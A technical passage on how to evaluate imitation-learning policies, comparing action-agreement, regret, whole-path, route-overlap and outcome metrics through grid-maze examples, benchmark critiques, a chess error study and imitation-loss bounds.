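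The average move number of the first mistake can mislead because perfect games have no first mistake. Kong and colleagues leave perfect games out of this average, so an agent that always makes its first mistake on move 12 would look better than one that plays nine perfect games and makes a mistake on move 3 of the tenth. They also report the share of perfect games, which prevents this misreading.

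### One step at a time or the whole path

One wrong step can ruin a run, so some evaluations count a run as correct only if every step is. Policies with the same per-step accuracy can score very differently on this measure. Suppose a policy gets 99% of steps right and each run has 100 steps. If it makes exactly one mistake per run, no runs are correct. If its mistakes are independent, about 37% of runs are correct. If all its mistakes fall in one run out of every hundred, 99% are correct.

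Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) report both per-token and whole-path accuracy in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*. They trained small neural networks on 100,000 solved mazes to write out the shortest path as a sequence of tokens. In one type of maze, the tokens are the coordinates of the cells. On unseen 30×30 mazes of this type, their best network got 96.5% of tokens right but only 85.5% of complete paths.

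These paths have at least 30 steps, so with 3.5% of all tokens wrong, independent errors would have left at most about a third of the paths intact. The errors are instead concentrated in 14.5% of paths. If the paths are of similar length, about a quarter of the tokens in a failed path are wrong.

An exact-match score counts different kinds of failure as the same. Where a maze has several shortest paths, the data set contains only one, and Nolte and colleagues show predicted paths that were equally short but counted as wrong. About half of the failures were outputs that did not form a readable path. An oracle allows a better test, which checks that each step is legal, that the path ends at the goal, and that its length equals the shortest distance.

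*Prefix accuracy*, the share of cases in which the first N actions all match, lies between the two kinds of score. Arghal and colleagues use it to compare plans decoded from a language model's internal activity with the actions the model then took, but it works equally well with an oracle's path. Random guessing among four actions scores 0.25^N, which falls quickly as N grows.

Whole-path scoring has a counterpart in theory. Foster and colleagues define ρ as the probability that the imitator's and the expert's choices differ at least once in a run. If R is the largest possible difference in total reward between runs, then

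expert's expected reward − imitator's expected reward ≤ R · ρ

An imitator that departs from the expert in one run in a hundred loses at most 1% of R. ρ is the same whether the states come from the expert's runs or the imitator's, because both visit the same states until their actions first differ.

When the expert randomises, ρ fails in the same way as accuracy. On the 5×5 grid, every run passes through at least four cells with a tie. If the expert tosses a fair coin in each of them, an exact copy making its own tosses will differ from the expert somewhere in at least 15 of 16 runs. Foster and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of whole trajectories using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for an exact copy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both this distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between trajectories as natural measures of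 imitation.

The reward lost is at most 4R · H² if the expert is deterministic. If the expert randomises, the bound gains a term proportional to √H², which is much larger than H² when the distance is small. For example, if H² is 0.0001, √H² is 0.01. This term also depends on how much the values of the expert's actions vary, and it vanishes if the expert randomises only between equally good actions.

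These bounds guarantee a small loss when the distance is small, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large. Our right-first imitator never follows the same trajectory as the down-first expert, so its distance is 2, the maximum, but its loss is zero.

### Comparing routes and visited states

Some metrics compare where two policies go and set aside the individual actions. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of states that two paths share by the number of states in either of them:

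J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

The right-first and down-first paths have nine cells each and share only the start and the goal, so J = 2/16. Arghal and colleagues describe their version as an overlap of state-action pairs, but their formula counts states. Counting pairs would give a similarity of zero here, because the two paths leave the start in different directions.

Gavenski and colleagues discuss metrics that add up the distance between corresponding points of two trajectories:

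d = (Σ |x_i − y_i|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the Manhattan distance. They warn that an agent that follows its teacher and stops just before the goal can look better than one that reaches the goal by another route. This happens on the grid, where an imitator that copies the expert but stops one cell short of the goal has a Jaccard similarity of 8/9 and a Manhattan distance of 1. The right-first imitator, which reaches the goal, has a distance of 32.

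To compare policies over many runs, one can use the *state-visit distribution*. Morin and colleagues define it as

p_π(s) = (1/T) Σ p_t(s)

where p_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t and T is the number of steps. The *total variation distance*, ½ Σ |p_π(s) − p_E(s)|, then measures how far the imitator's visits differ from the expert's. In our example each walker acts in eight cells, they share only the start, and the distance is 7/8.

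A large distance is a useful warning that the imitator operates in places where the expert never acted, but it does not show whether that is harmful. The distance also leaves out the actions and their order, so it can be zero even when two policies act differently. For example, a walker circling a 2×2 block clockwise and one circling it anticlockwise visit the four cells equally often but take different actions in every cell.

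### Outcome metrics

*Success rate* is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. It requires no oracle, but a walker who arrives in 80 moves scores the same as one who arrives in 8.

*Total reward*, averaged over rollouts, includes the delay. Many papers rescale it so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. Gavenski and colleagues give the formula:

performance = (imitator − random) / (teacher − random)

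If the random policy performs very badly, normalised scores can make large differences look small. Suppose the teacher's total reward in the grid is −8 and a random walker's is −50. An imitator that takes 12 moves, 50% more than necessary, still scores 0.90.

*Path-length-weighted success*, a common metric in robot navigation, multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest possible length to the actual one:

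(1/N) Σ S_i · L_i / max(P_i, L_i)

In rollout i, S_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L_i is the length of the shortest path, and P_i is the length of the path taken. A policy that always arrives in 16 moves when the shortest path takes 8 scores 0.5, and so does a policy that arrives in 8 moves half the time and otherwise fails.

*GCImOpt* (2026), which trains imitators on optimal trajectories for control tasks, reports the success rate separately from the percentage by which the cost of successful runs exceeds the optimum, 100 × (J − J*)/J*. Because the second measure excludes failed runs, a policy that succeeds only on easy tasks may look very efficient.

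*Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, combines success and speed in another score, (2 − success rate) × average successful time, where lower is better. This counts each failure as twice the policy's own average time for a success. A robot that succeeds in half its attempts, averaging 10 seconds per success, scores 15, which beats a robot that always succeeds but averages 16 seconds. The score is undefined for a robot that never succeeds.

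None of these outcome metrics shows how a policy loses time. A walker in the grid might take 16 moves because it steps away from the goal four times or because it bumps into the edge eight times. Success, reward and path-length-weighted success are the same in both cases, but set agreement is 75% for stepping away and 50% for bumping into the edge.

### The metrics side by side

| Metric | What it needs from the oracle | What it detects | What it misses |
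|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label agreement | One optimal action per state | Departures from one particular choice | Equally good alternatives; cost of mistakes |
| Set agreement | All optimal actions | Every suboptimal action | Cost and order of mistakes; lack of progress if the values do not register it |
| Mean regret | Values of all actions | Average cost of mistakes | Rare, very costly mistakes |
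| Worst regret | Values of all actions | The costliest mistake tested | Its frequency; untested states |
| Log loss, Kullback-Leibler divergence | Nothing if the expert is the reference | Wrong probabilities | Whether the expert's own actions were good |
| Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distance between actions | All optimal actions and a rule for splitting ties | Differences in how often the policy takes each action | Cost; whether a difference is a mistake or a preference |
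| Kendall's tau | A ranking of all actions | Poor ordering of the alternatives | Whether the error affects the action taken |
| First mistake, longest chain | All optimal actions along the trace | When mistakes happen | Cost of mistakes |
| Whole-path match | One optimal path, or the shortest length | Any mistake on the path | Number and cost of mistakes |
| Path overlap or distance | An optimal path | A different route | Equally good routes; whether the policy arrives |
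| State-visit distance | Rollouts of an optimal policy | Drift into other states | Actions and their order |
| Success rate | Nothing | Failure to reach the goal | Detours and near misses |
| Total reward | Nothing, or V* at the start to measure the gap | Overall loss | Where the loss arose |
| Path-length-weighted success | Shortest path length | Failures and detours combined | Which of the two caused the loss |

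## What do optimal actions reveal that reward and success rate miss?

A policy can get an excellent outcome score without reacting to anything. Gavenski and Rodrigues showed this in MountainCar, a standard test where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to build momentum. Each time step subtracts one point, and the task counts as solved at an average score of −110 or better. They recorded one expert run that scored −106.45, then replayed its actions blindly in 100 new runs. The replays averaged −104.87, better than the recorded run. Blind replay also nearly matched the expert in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart.

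In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, a policy that looked up the recorded state closest to the current one and performed the expert's action from it earned 3,530 points on average, against the expert's 3,536. Such shortcuts work partly because new runs start almost where the recorded ones did. Across 100,000 random starts of MountainCar, position and velocity together differed from the nearest training start by about 0.002 on average. A score of −105 in MountainCar is no evidence that a new method has learned to drive the car, though it may have.

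Success rates on real robots can hide the same thing. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup to train a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. With the cup in its training positions, the policy succeeded every time, and so did a lookup table that finds the most similar recorded observation and plays back the actions that followed it. Only the actions showed that the diffusion policy was also repeating recorded sequences almost exactly, even when a picture of a cat or a dog replaced one of its camera views. The experiment covered one task with little data, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for larger data sets.

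Replay is a useful baseline because it works much better in some tasks than in others. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for dexterous robot hands, restored the starting state of each of 4,112 demonstrations and executed the recorded actions without feedback. Overall, 78% succeeded again, but the rate was 98% for opening and closing tasks and 65% for insertion and assembly, where small deviations matter more. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time from recorded starts is therefore unremarkable at opening and closing, but at insertion and assembly it has probably learned to correct itself.

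Even a brief look at a policy's actions can sometimes raise doubts about its score. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes robot policies with high success rates on LIBERO, a popular manipulation benchmark, that go through the original grasping motion even when the target object is gone. The paper rightly adds that this does not prove memorisation. Where optimal actions are known, one can also count how often a policy goes wrong, in which states and in which direction.

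### A maze benchmark and its missing column

In response, Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a grid maze environment that stores each maze as a graph. Cells are nodes, and an edge joins two cells if no wall separates them. The graph makes it easy to compute every route to the goal and to check that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Researchers can change the walls, the start and the goal separately.

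In one variant of Labyrinth, the agent must fetch a key before it can pass a door. The door is on a cell that every route to the goal shares, and the key is off all of those routes, so an agent is unlikely to pick up the key by accident. In another variant, ice makes one route deadly, but at least one other route stays safe. A third shows the agent only its immediate surroundings.

The main benchmark uses 5×5 mazes with the start in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right. It compares six methods:

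- BC is plain behaviour cloning.
- DAgger also asks the expert about states that the imitator reaches.
- GAIL trains the imitator against a second network that tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's.
- SQIL is reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstrations.
- BCO and IUPE use only the demonstrated states and infer the actions.

The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal. In the last two rows, the walls stay the same, and either the start alone or both the start and the goal move.

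| | BC | DAgger | GAIL | BCO | SQIL | IUPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 37% | 57% | 61% | 70% | 4% | 75% |
| Validation mazes | 6% | 5% | 9% | 2% | 1% | 21% |
| Test mazes | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| New start | 40% | 62% | 68% | 73% | 9% | 80% |
| New start and goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Behaviour cloning solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on, so a large part of its trouble with new mazes was too little training. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained it for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 1,000, it solved 100% of the training mazes, 41% of the validation mazes and 34% of the test mazes. With ResNet-18, a stronger network for processing the maze images, it solved 100%, 56% and 53%.

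They believe that even these better policies recognise patterns of walls without having learned to navigate. That may be right, but a 53% success rate is compatible with several explanations. The policy might choose well almost everywhere but fail at one kind of junction, or it might recognise the layouts of mazes that resemble its training mazes and fail in the rest.

The benchmark's other measure, average reward, hardly helps. A move in a 5×5 maze costs 0.004 and arriving by the shortest route brings the total to 1, whereas a run that never arrives ends at −4. Ten wasted moves therefore cost 0.04, and failure costs 5. For every method except IUPE, the reported reward is within 0.05 of

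5 × success rate − 4

so the two columns say nearly the same thing. (IUPE's training reward of 0.27 is higher than a success rate of 75% allows. It probably lacks a minus sign.)

If each move reduces the reward by 0.004, a total of −4 means that a failed run lasts 1,000 moves. Moving at random for that long would reach the goal in most mazes of this size, so policies that reach it in 3% of the test mazes are probably getting stuck, for instance by walking into the same wall until time runs out. A policy that gets stuck after seven correct moves scores the same as one that gets stuck at the start.

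The benchmark tables don't report agreement with the optimal actions, although Labyrinth provides them. A 5×5 maze has 24 cells that require a decision, so 100 test mazes would provide 2,400 comparisons per method, in addition to 100 successes or failures.

Those comparisons could help explain at least two puzzling results. First, all six methods do slightly better from a new start than from the original one. They may handle unfamiliar starts well, or the new starts may be closer to the goal than the original start in the opposite corner. Comparing how often the methods agree with the optimal actions at equal distances from the goal would distinguish these explanations. Second, SQIL is usually the weakest method, but it has the highest success rate in smaller mazes when start and goal both move (31% in 3×3 mazes and 21% in 4×4 mazes). It may have learned something about goals that the others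 did not, or it may wander more and so get stuck less. If it is wandering, it would agree with the optimal actions about as often as a random policy.

### In which states do the mistakes occur?

An oracle can also help break down success rates. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses breadth-first search to place intermediate goals along the shortest path through a maze. In its largest maze, every method has a success rate of zero for the distant goals, but success falls faster with distance for some methods than for others. This breakdown shows how far a policy gets, but not in which states it chose badly.

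Arghal and colleagues did look at individual choices, though their agent was not an imitation-learned policy. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, with a text map of a grid and asked for one move at a time towards the goal. The grids had five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination and used a search algorithm to find the optimal moves.

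The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% without walls to 67% in the densest mazes. It also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. The decline with distance may just reflect grid size and wall density, because states 20 steps from the goal are common only in large or heavily walled grids. It therefore doesn't show by itself that the model plans poorly over long distances. When Arghal and colleagues compared grids of the same size and density, distance made a clear difference only in the larger ones.

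Ties distort the comparison across densities. A random policy would be right up to half the time in an open grid, but only 25% of the time in a maze without loops. Some of the fall from 100% to 67% reflects the smaller chance of being right by luck. One can correct for this by measuring how much of the gap between chance and perfection a policy closes:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the densest mazes, this gives (0.67 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 56%. The fully open grids still get 100%, so the decline remains and is larger than in the raw figures.

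### Changing one thing and keeping the difficulty

Slicing compares separate grids, which may differ in ways nobody recorded. A cleaner test changes one feature of a grid and keeps its difficulty the same. Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest path, and the optimal moves change predictably. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither the success rate nor the share of optimal moves differed significantly for any of the four changes.

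They conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. However, their test can miss a bias toward one direction. A policy that tends to go right does well when the goal is on the right and badly in the mirror image. If goals are on the left as often as on the right, the gains and losses cancel, and a test of the average difference doesn't detect the bias.

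A test for such habits should therefore use the absolute difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, takes the absolute difference between a model's evaluations of a position and its mirror image. If a policy behaves somewhat randomly, absolute differences are never quite zero, so one needs to compare them with the differences between repeated runs on the same grid. Another option is to calculate agreement separately for states where the best move is left, right, up or down.

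Imitators are especially likely to have such habits because their demonstrations can contain them. With Labyrinth's standard start and goal, most demonstrated moves go up or right. The 0% success rate after both the start and goal were moved would fit a policy that had learned to prefer those directions, but moving the start and goal also changes the distance and the route. Rotating the maze by 180 degrees would change only the directions.

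### In which direction do the mistakes go?

Where a wrong move leads may hint at its cause. Arghal and colleagues tested this with a model that, in one set of grids, had to fetch a key to get past a locked door. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless.

The model's success rate changed little. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and does not fully suppress this association when the key has no use.

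The 75% is hard to interpret without a baseline, which they do not give. In a corridor with the goal on the right and the key on the left, the only wrong move that takes the agent to another cell leads towards the key, whatever the reason for the mistake. A fair baseline would be the percentage of all non-optimal moves available in those states that lead towards the key. Running the agent in the same grids without a key would be better still. The 75% is also based on few mistakes. If a run takes about ten moves, 100 runs contain fewer than thirty non-optimal moves. The 17% pickup rate is probably stronger evidence that the key distracts the model, though it needs the same control.

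Another test used grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. Each grid had an otherwise identical version without the key.

| | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

With the key present, the model made a larger share of optimal moves but reached the goal less often. This can happen if some runs contain several harmless detours while others never recover from a single mistake. But both differences are small enough to be chance. The success rates differ by only four points across 100 pairs, and Arghal and colleagues report no test for either difference.

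The 67.3% figure reflects a preference between two optimal routes, which neither success nor set agreement measures. A model with no preference between them would be unlikely to produce a figure this high. Attributing the preference to the key would also require knowing how often the model took the same route in the twin grid, since it might have favoured that side anyway.

A policy's moves can also be compared with the optimal moves for the environment as the policy seems to represent it. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the language model's internal activity, then computed the optimal moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. They infer that many mistakes come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

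Some of that 58% is probably coincidence, because a wrong move has a fair chance of being optimal on any map that differs from the real one. The reconstructions are also rough, with about a quarter or more of the cells wrong. Overall, the model's moves fit the real map (87% optimal) better than the reconstructed one (82.5%). The approach is still promising because it offers a way to investigate whether a policy misread the maze or read it correctly and planned badly, which a success rate does not.

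### Separating difficulty from skill

Mistakes depend on who is choosing and on how hard the choice is. Outcome scores and raw agreement rates both mix these two factors. The best demonstration of how to separate them is a study of human chess players. Anderson and colleagues collected about 200 million amateur games from an online chess server and a million games from international tournaments. They used a six-piece tablebase to grade 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

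For each decision they recorded three things. Skill was the player's Elo rating, a number based on past results; a player rated 400 points above the opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Time was the number of seconds left on the clock, which they studied in amateur games with three minutes per player. Difficulty was the share of legal moves that are errors, which they call the *blunder potential*:

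β = number of errors available / number of legal moves

β is also the probability that a player choosing at random would make an error, so it is the chance baseline for a single state. Calculating it requires an oracle that can judge every move in a position, including those that nobody played.

A simple model fits the error rates well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular error. Then

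error rate = β / (β + c(1 − β))

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives the following rates:

| β | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

At any given difficulty, the tournament players make far fewer errors than the amateurs. But they make more errors in the hardest positions than amateurs do in easy ones, so a comparison that ignored difficulty could wrongly rank the amateurs as better. Among the amateurs, raising the difficulty β by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the rating by 600 points did. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left made fewer errors at β = 0.4 than players rated 1800 with about 50 seconds left did at β = 0.8.

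The formula would be just as useful for imitators. Suppose two policies each agree with the oracle in 90% of states, but the first faced states with β = 0.3 and the second faced states with β = 0.8. Their agreement rates look equally good, but solving for c gives about 4 for the first and 36 for the second, so the second is much better at telling good moves from bad ones. This assumes that a policy is equally likely to choose any of the bad moves in a state, which is rarely exactly true, so c is a summary and can't replace testing both policies in the same states.

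Anderson and colleagues compared the three factors by training a program to predict whether a player would err. Half the decisions in the data set were errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time using measures of difficulty, 73% using β alone, 55% using ratings alone, and 53% using the clock alone. Neither ratings nor the clock improved the prediction once difficulty was included.

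Skill may matter more than its predictive power suggests, because how well a factor predicts errors depends on how much it varies in the data, and positions vary enormously. So the researchers held the position constant, which was possible because some endgames recur thousands of times. In 25 positions with at least 500 errors each, the rating alone predicted errors with 62% accuracy, and the clock with 54%.

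Fixing the position also showed that stronger players made more errors than weaker ones in a few common positions, which an average over positions would have hidden. These were winning positions in which the worst possible result was a draw, so the players had nothing to gain by giving up the win. Anderson and colleagues do not explain the effect. It may come from a rule of thumb that good players have learned but that fails in these positions, and an imitator trained on good players might well inherit it.

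Comparing error rates across subsets of the data can mislead us about what causes errors. Error rates rose sharply when players had less than about ten seconds left, but players who spent longer on a move also erred more often, even in the same position. Players think longer when they do not know what to do, so the extra time presumably did not cause the errors. To measure the effect of extra time, one would have to control how long each player thinks, which is difficult with past games but easy with a program.

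### Combining the steps

An invented example shows how slicing, direction and controlled changes work together. Suppose that an imitator trained on Labyrinth's standard 5×5 mazes reaches the goal in few of the 100 test mazes. Testing it in all 2,400 states gives an agreement rate of 85%. We sort the states by their number of exits:

| State | Tested | Mistakes | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 600 | 30 | 5% |
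| Corridor | 1,300 | 130 | 10% |
| Junction | 500 | 200 | 40% |

Junctions make up about a fifth of the states but account for more than half of the mistakes. Of the 200 wrong moves at junctions, 170 go up or right, although only 45% of the wrong moves available there go in those directions. This is far from chance, and there are two plausible explanations. The imitator may favor up and right because most demonstrated moves went that way, or it may head straight for the goal, which is always in the upper right, without taking enough account of the walls.

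When an imitator's wrong moves tend to go up and right in mazes with the goal in the upper right, rotating every maze by 180 degrees can help explain why. The goal is then in the lower left. If the wrong moves still go up and right, the imitator has learned to favor those directions regardless of where the goal is, and demonstrations with more varied starts and goals should help. If they now go down and left, it is heading for the goal, and a network that processes the walls more accurately may be the better remedy. The success rate could be equally low in both cases.

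Slicing the data in more ways makes it more likely that some slice looks bad by chance. Testing 20 independent slices at the usual 5% significance threshold produces one false alarm on average. Mistakes within the same maze are also related, so 200 mistakes from 100 mazes carry less information than 200 mistakes from 200 different mazes. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the comparison on new mazes, which a program can generate and solve in moments.

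## Why can the same agreement rate go with success or failure?

An agreement rate depends on how many mistakes a policy makes in the tested states, but the policy's success depends on where those mistakes occur and what they lead to. An artificial maze shows how the same agreement rate can go with either success or failure.

### A corridor and a side room

A corridor has 99 cells, numbered from left to right, and the goal is just beyond cell 99. The walker starts in cell 1, and the best action in every corridor cell is to go right. A door in cell 20 opens into a side room with another 99 cells, which the walker doesn't need to enter. In the side room, the best action is always a step towards the door. Each move gives a reward of -1, and we stop the run after 200 moves.

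Policy A takes the best action everywhere except in cell 50, where it goes left. Once it reaches cell 50, it would move back and forth between cells 49 and 50 forever. Policy B goes right in every corridor cell but would walk into a wall in every cell of the side room. It never enters the side room, so it reaches the goal in the minimum 99 moves.

| How the states count | Agreement of A | Agreement of B |
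|---|---|---|
| All 198 states equally | 99.5% | 50% |
| As often as the expert visits them | 99% | 100% |
| As often as the policy itself visits them in 200 moves | 62% | 100% |

If every state counts equally, A agrees with the oracle in 197 states and B in 99. The expert visits each of the 99 corridor cells once and never enters the side room, so among the states the expert visits, A is wrong in one and B in none. When A follows its own policy for 200 moves, it makes 76 of them from cell 50, and all 76 are wrong. In a longer run, its agreement with the oracle would approach 50%.

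Equal weights would be misleading even if the walker could start in any of the 198 cells, because B would reach the goal from half of them and A only from the 49 cells to the right of cell 50. Weighting mistakes by their regret still favors A. A step to the left has a regret of 2 and walking into a wall has a regret of 1, so with equal weights on the cells, A's mean regret is 0.01 and B's is 0.5.

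B's agreement rate on the expert's states is one percentage point higher than A's, but that gap doesn't show that A always fails. A policy that goes left with 1% probability in every corridor cell also has 99% agreement on the expert's states, but it reaches the goal after about 101 moves on average.

### Which regrets add up to the lost reward

The *performance difference lemma* is the general form of the rule from the nine-cell maze that the regrets along a policy's own path add up, on average, to the reward it loses. For a run of H steps,

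V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁) = E_π[ Σ (V*_t(s_t) − Q*_t(s_t,a_t)) ], summed over steps t = 1 to H

V^π(s₁) is the expected total reward of policy π from the starting state, and E_π is the average over runs in which π acts. H now stands for the horizon instead of the Hellinger distance. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) proves the lemma in this form. If the regret in each state is the same at every step, we can instead multiply each state's regret by the expected number of visits to it and sum over states. Policy B's 99 mistakes in the side room therefore contribute nothing.

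Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) prove a version of the lemma in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let π choose the first t actions and let an optimal policy choose the rest. The expected reward is V* when t = 0 and V^π when t = H. Increasing t by one lets π choose one more action, in a state that its earlier actions led to. The optimal policy still chooses every action after that, so the expected loss is the regret of that one action. Adding up the losses from all H increases gives the lemma.

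We can check this for policy A. It uses all 200 moves where 99 would do, so it loses 101 moves. Its first 50 mistakes lose 2 moves each. At the 51st mistake, the goal is 50 moves away and 51 moves remain, so the step back puts the goal out of reach and loses 1 move. The last 25 mistakes lose nothing, because by then the walker can no longer arrive in time. These losses add up to 101 moves.

The lemma also holds with an expert in place of the optimal policy. The regrets are then relative to the expert and can be negative where the imitator chooses a better action than the expert would. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) state the lemma this way in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* and credit Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002).

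We can also count disagreements along the expert's path instead of the imitator's. The loss from a disagreement is then the number of extra moves the imitator uses by making its own move rather than the expert's, if it plays the rest of the run itself in both cases. A disagrees with the expert only once on that path, in cell 50, and loses 101 moves. If it were given the correct move there, it would finish in 50 moves, but on its own it uses up the remaining 151. An oracle that returns Q* cannot supply the loss of 101, because Q* assumes optimal play afterwards.

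### How one percent of errors can ruin a run

Counting along the expert's path leads to a classic bound on the loss from imitation. Suppose that each step is worth between 0 and 1, and that the imitator disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states on the expert's path. A run then contains εH disagreements on average, and each can cost at most H, so

expert's expected reward − imitator's expected reward ≤ εH · H = εH²

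This quadratic bound goes back to *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains it informally. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error, that error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the imitator loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the run from 100 steps to 200 almost quadruples the expected loss, from 4.9 steps to 18.8.

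The loss grows more slowly if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single action can cost when the expert takes over afterwards; this is essentially the recoverability parameter μ of Foster and colleagues. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that

expert's expected reward − imitator's expected reward ≤ u · H · ε

where ε is now the error rate on the *imitator's* states. This follows directly from the lemma, since the imitator makes εH mistakes on average and each costs at most u. If u stays the same as runs get longer, the loss is proportional to H.

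An imitator that errs at random in 1% of its moves has an agreement rate of 99%. On a route of 100 correct moves where any error is fatal, it succeeds about 37% of the time, as in the earlier example of whole-path scoring. If an error only sets it back one step, it gains 0.98 steps per move on average and arrives after about 100/0.98 ≈ 102 moves.

An imitator can fail even when its mistakes are recoverable. In the corridor, u is 2 because an expert could undo any of A's errors in one move, but A never makes that move. The linear bound still holds. A's error rate on the states it visits is 38%, so the bound is 2 × 200 × 0.38 = 152, which is more than the 101 it loses. Using A's error rate on the expert's states instead would give a bound of about 4, which is far too low. The linear bound therefore requires measuring errors in the imitator's own rollouts, and training on the states it visits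 is one way to keep those errors rare.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and researchers have debated how often it matters. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's original example of quadratic loss, behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. But they also construct problems in which no learner can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. These problems are hard because the learner knows nothing about states that no earlier run has visited, and a wrong action in one can ruin the rest of the run.

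### Why the horizon can drop out

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the usual argument that plain behaviour cloning is unsuitable for long tasks. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that this depends on the loss function and on what the candidate policies have in common. For a deterministic expert and n demonstrations, they prove that a clone trained with log loss satisfies

expert's expected reward − clone's expected reward ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

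with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of the total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses from. H does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and a total reward between 0 and 1, about 850 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether a run takes a hundred steps or a million.

The reason is that, in a corridor without randomness, the total log loss along the expert's run is −ln of the probability that the imitator would repeat the entire run. Suppose one imitator is certain of the right move everywhere except in cell 50, where it gives that move a probability of 1%. Another gives the right move a probability of 95.5% in every cell. Both have a total log loss of about 4.6, so when they sample their actions, both have a 1% chance of repeating the run without a deviation. If each instead takes its most probable action, their agreement rates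 on the expert's states are 99% and 100%, which don't reflect how unlikely a flawless run is under sampling.

A small *average* log loss per step is therefore not enough over a long run. To repeat 1,000 steps flawlessly nine times out of ten, an imitator needs an average loss of about 0.0001. Foster and colleagues show that reaching this precision does not necessarily take more demonstrations, because a longer run also supplies more labels. They tested this prediction on a simulated walking robot, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 300. With rewards scaled to the same range, the imitators did no worse at longer horizons.

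The guarantee assumes that the same rule applies at every time step, as in a neural network that takes only the state as input, and that R does not grow with H. If the expert may follow an unrelated rule at each step, ln|Π| grows with H. If each step also adds its own reward, R grows with H too, and together these restore the quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues found unavoidable.

The other condition is that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, which is unlikely when a small network copies a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the case where none does, using the ratio of the clone's distance from the expert to the best candidate's distance, both measured over whole runs. It finds that, in the worst case, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better than a ratio proportional to H.

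*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that this factor comes from measuring the difference with the squared Hellinger distance. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence between whole runs, the factor is constant, and the horizon appears only in the part of the error that more data can reduce. This is an improvement, but the divergence between whole runs is itself a sum over steps, so it can still grow with the horizon. If the best candidate diverges from the expert by 0.01 per step, the total is 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000.

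### When small errors grow

With continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the log-loss guarantee fails in a more basic way. A deterministic imitator almost never outputs exactly the same number as the expert, so its probability of exactly repeating an expert's run is zero, even if every action is off by only a millionth. Whether the imitator succeeds depends on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies these errors.

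Suppose x is a robot's deviation from its intended path and the next deviation is 0.9x + a, where a is the control action. The expert does nothing (a = 0), and the deviation dies away. The imitator has learned a = 0.2x. In the demonstrations x never exceeds 0.005, so the imitator's actions are never off by more than 0.001. When the imitator controls the robot, each deviation is 1.1 times the previous one, so a deviation of 0.005 grows to about 69 after 100 steps.

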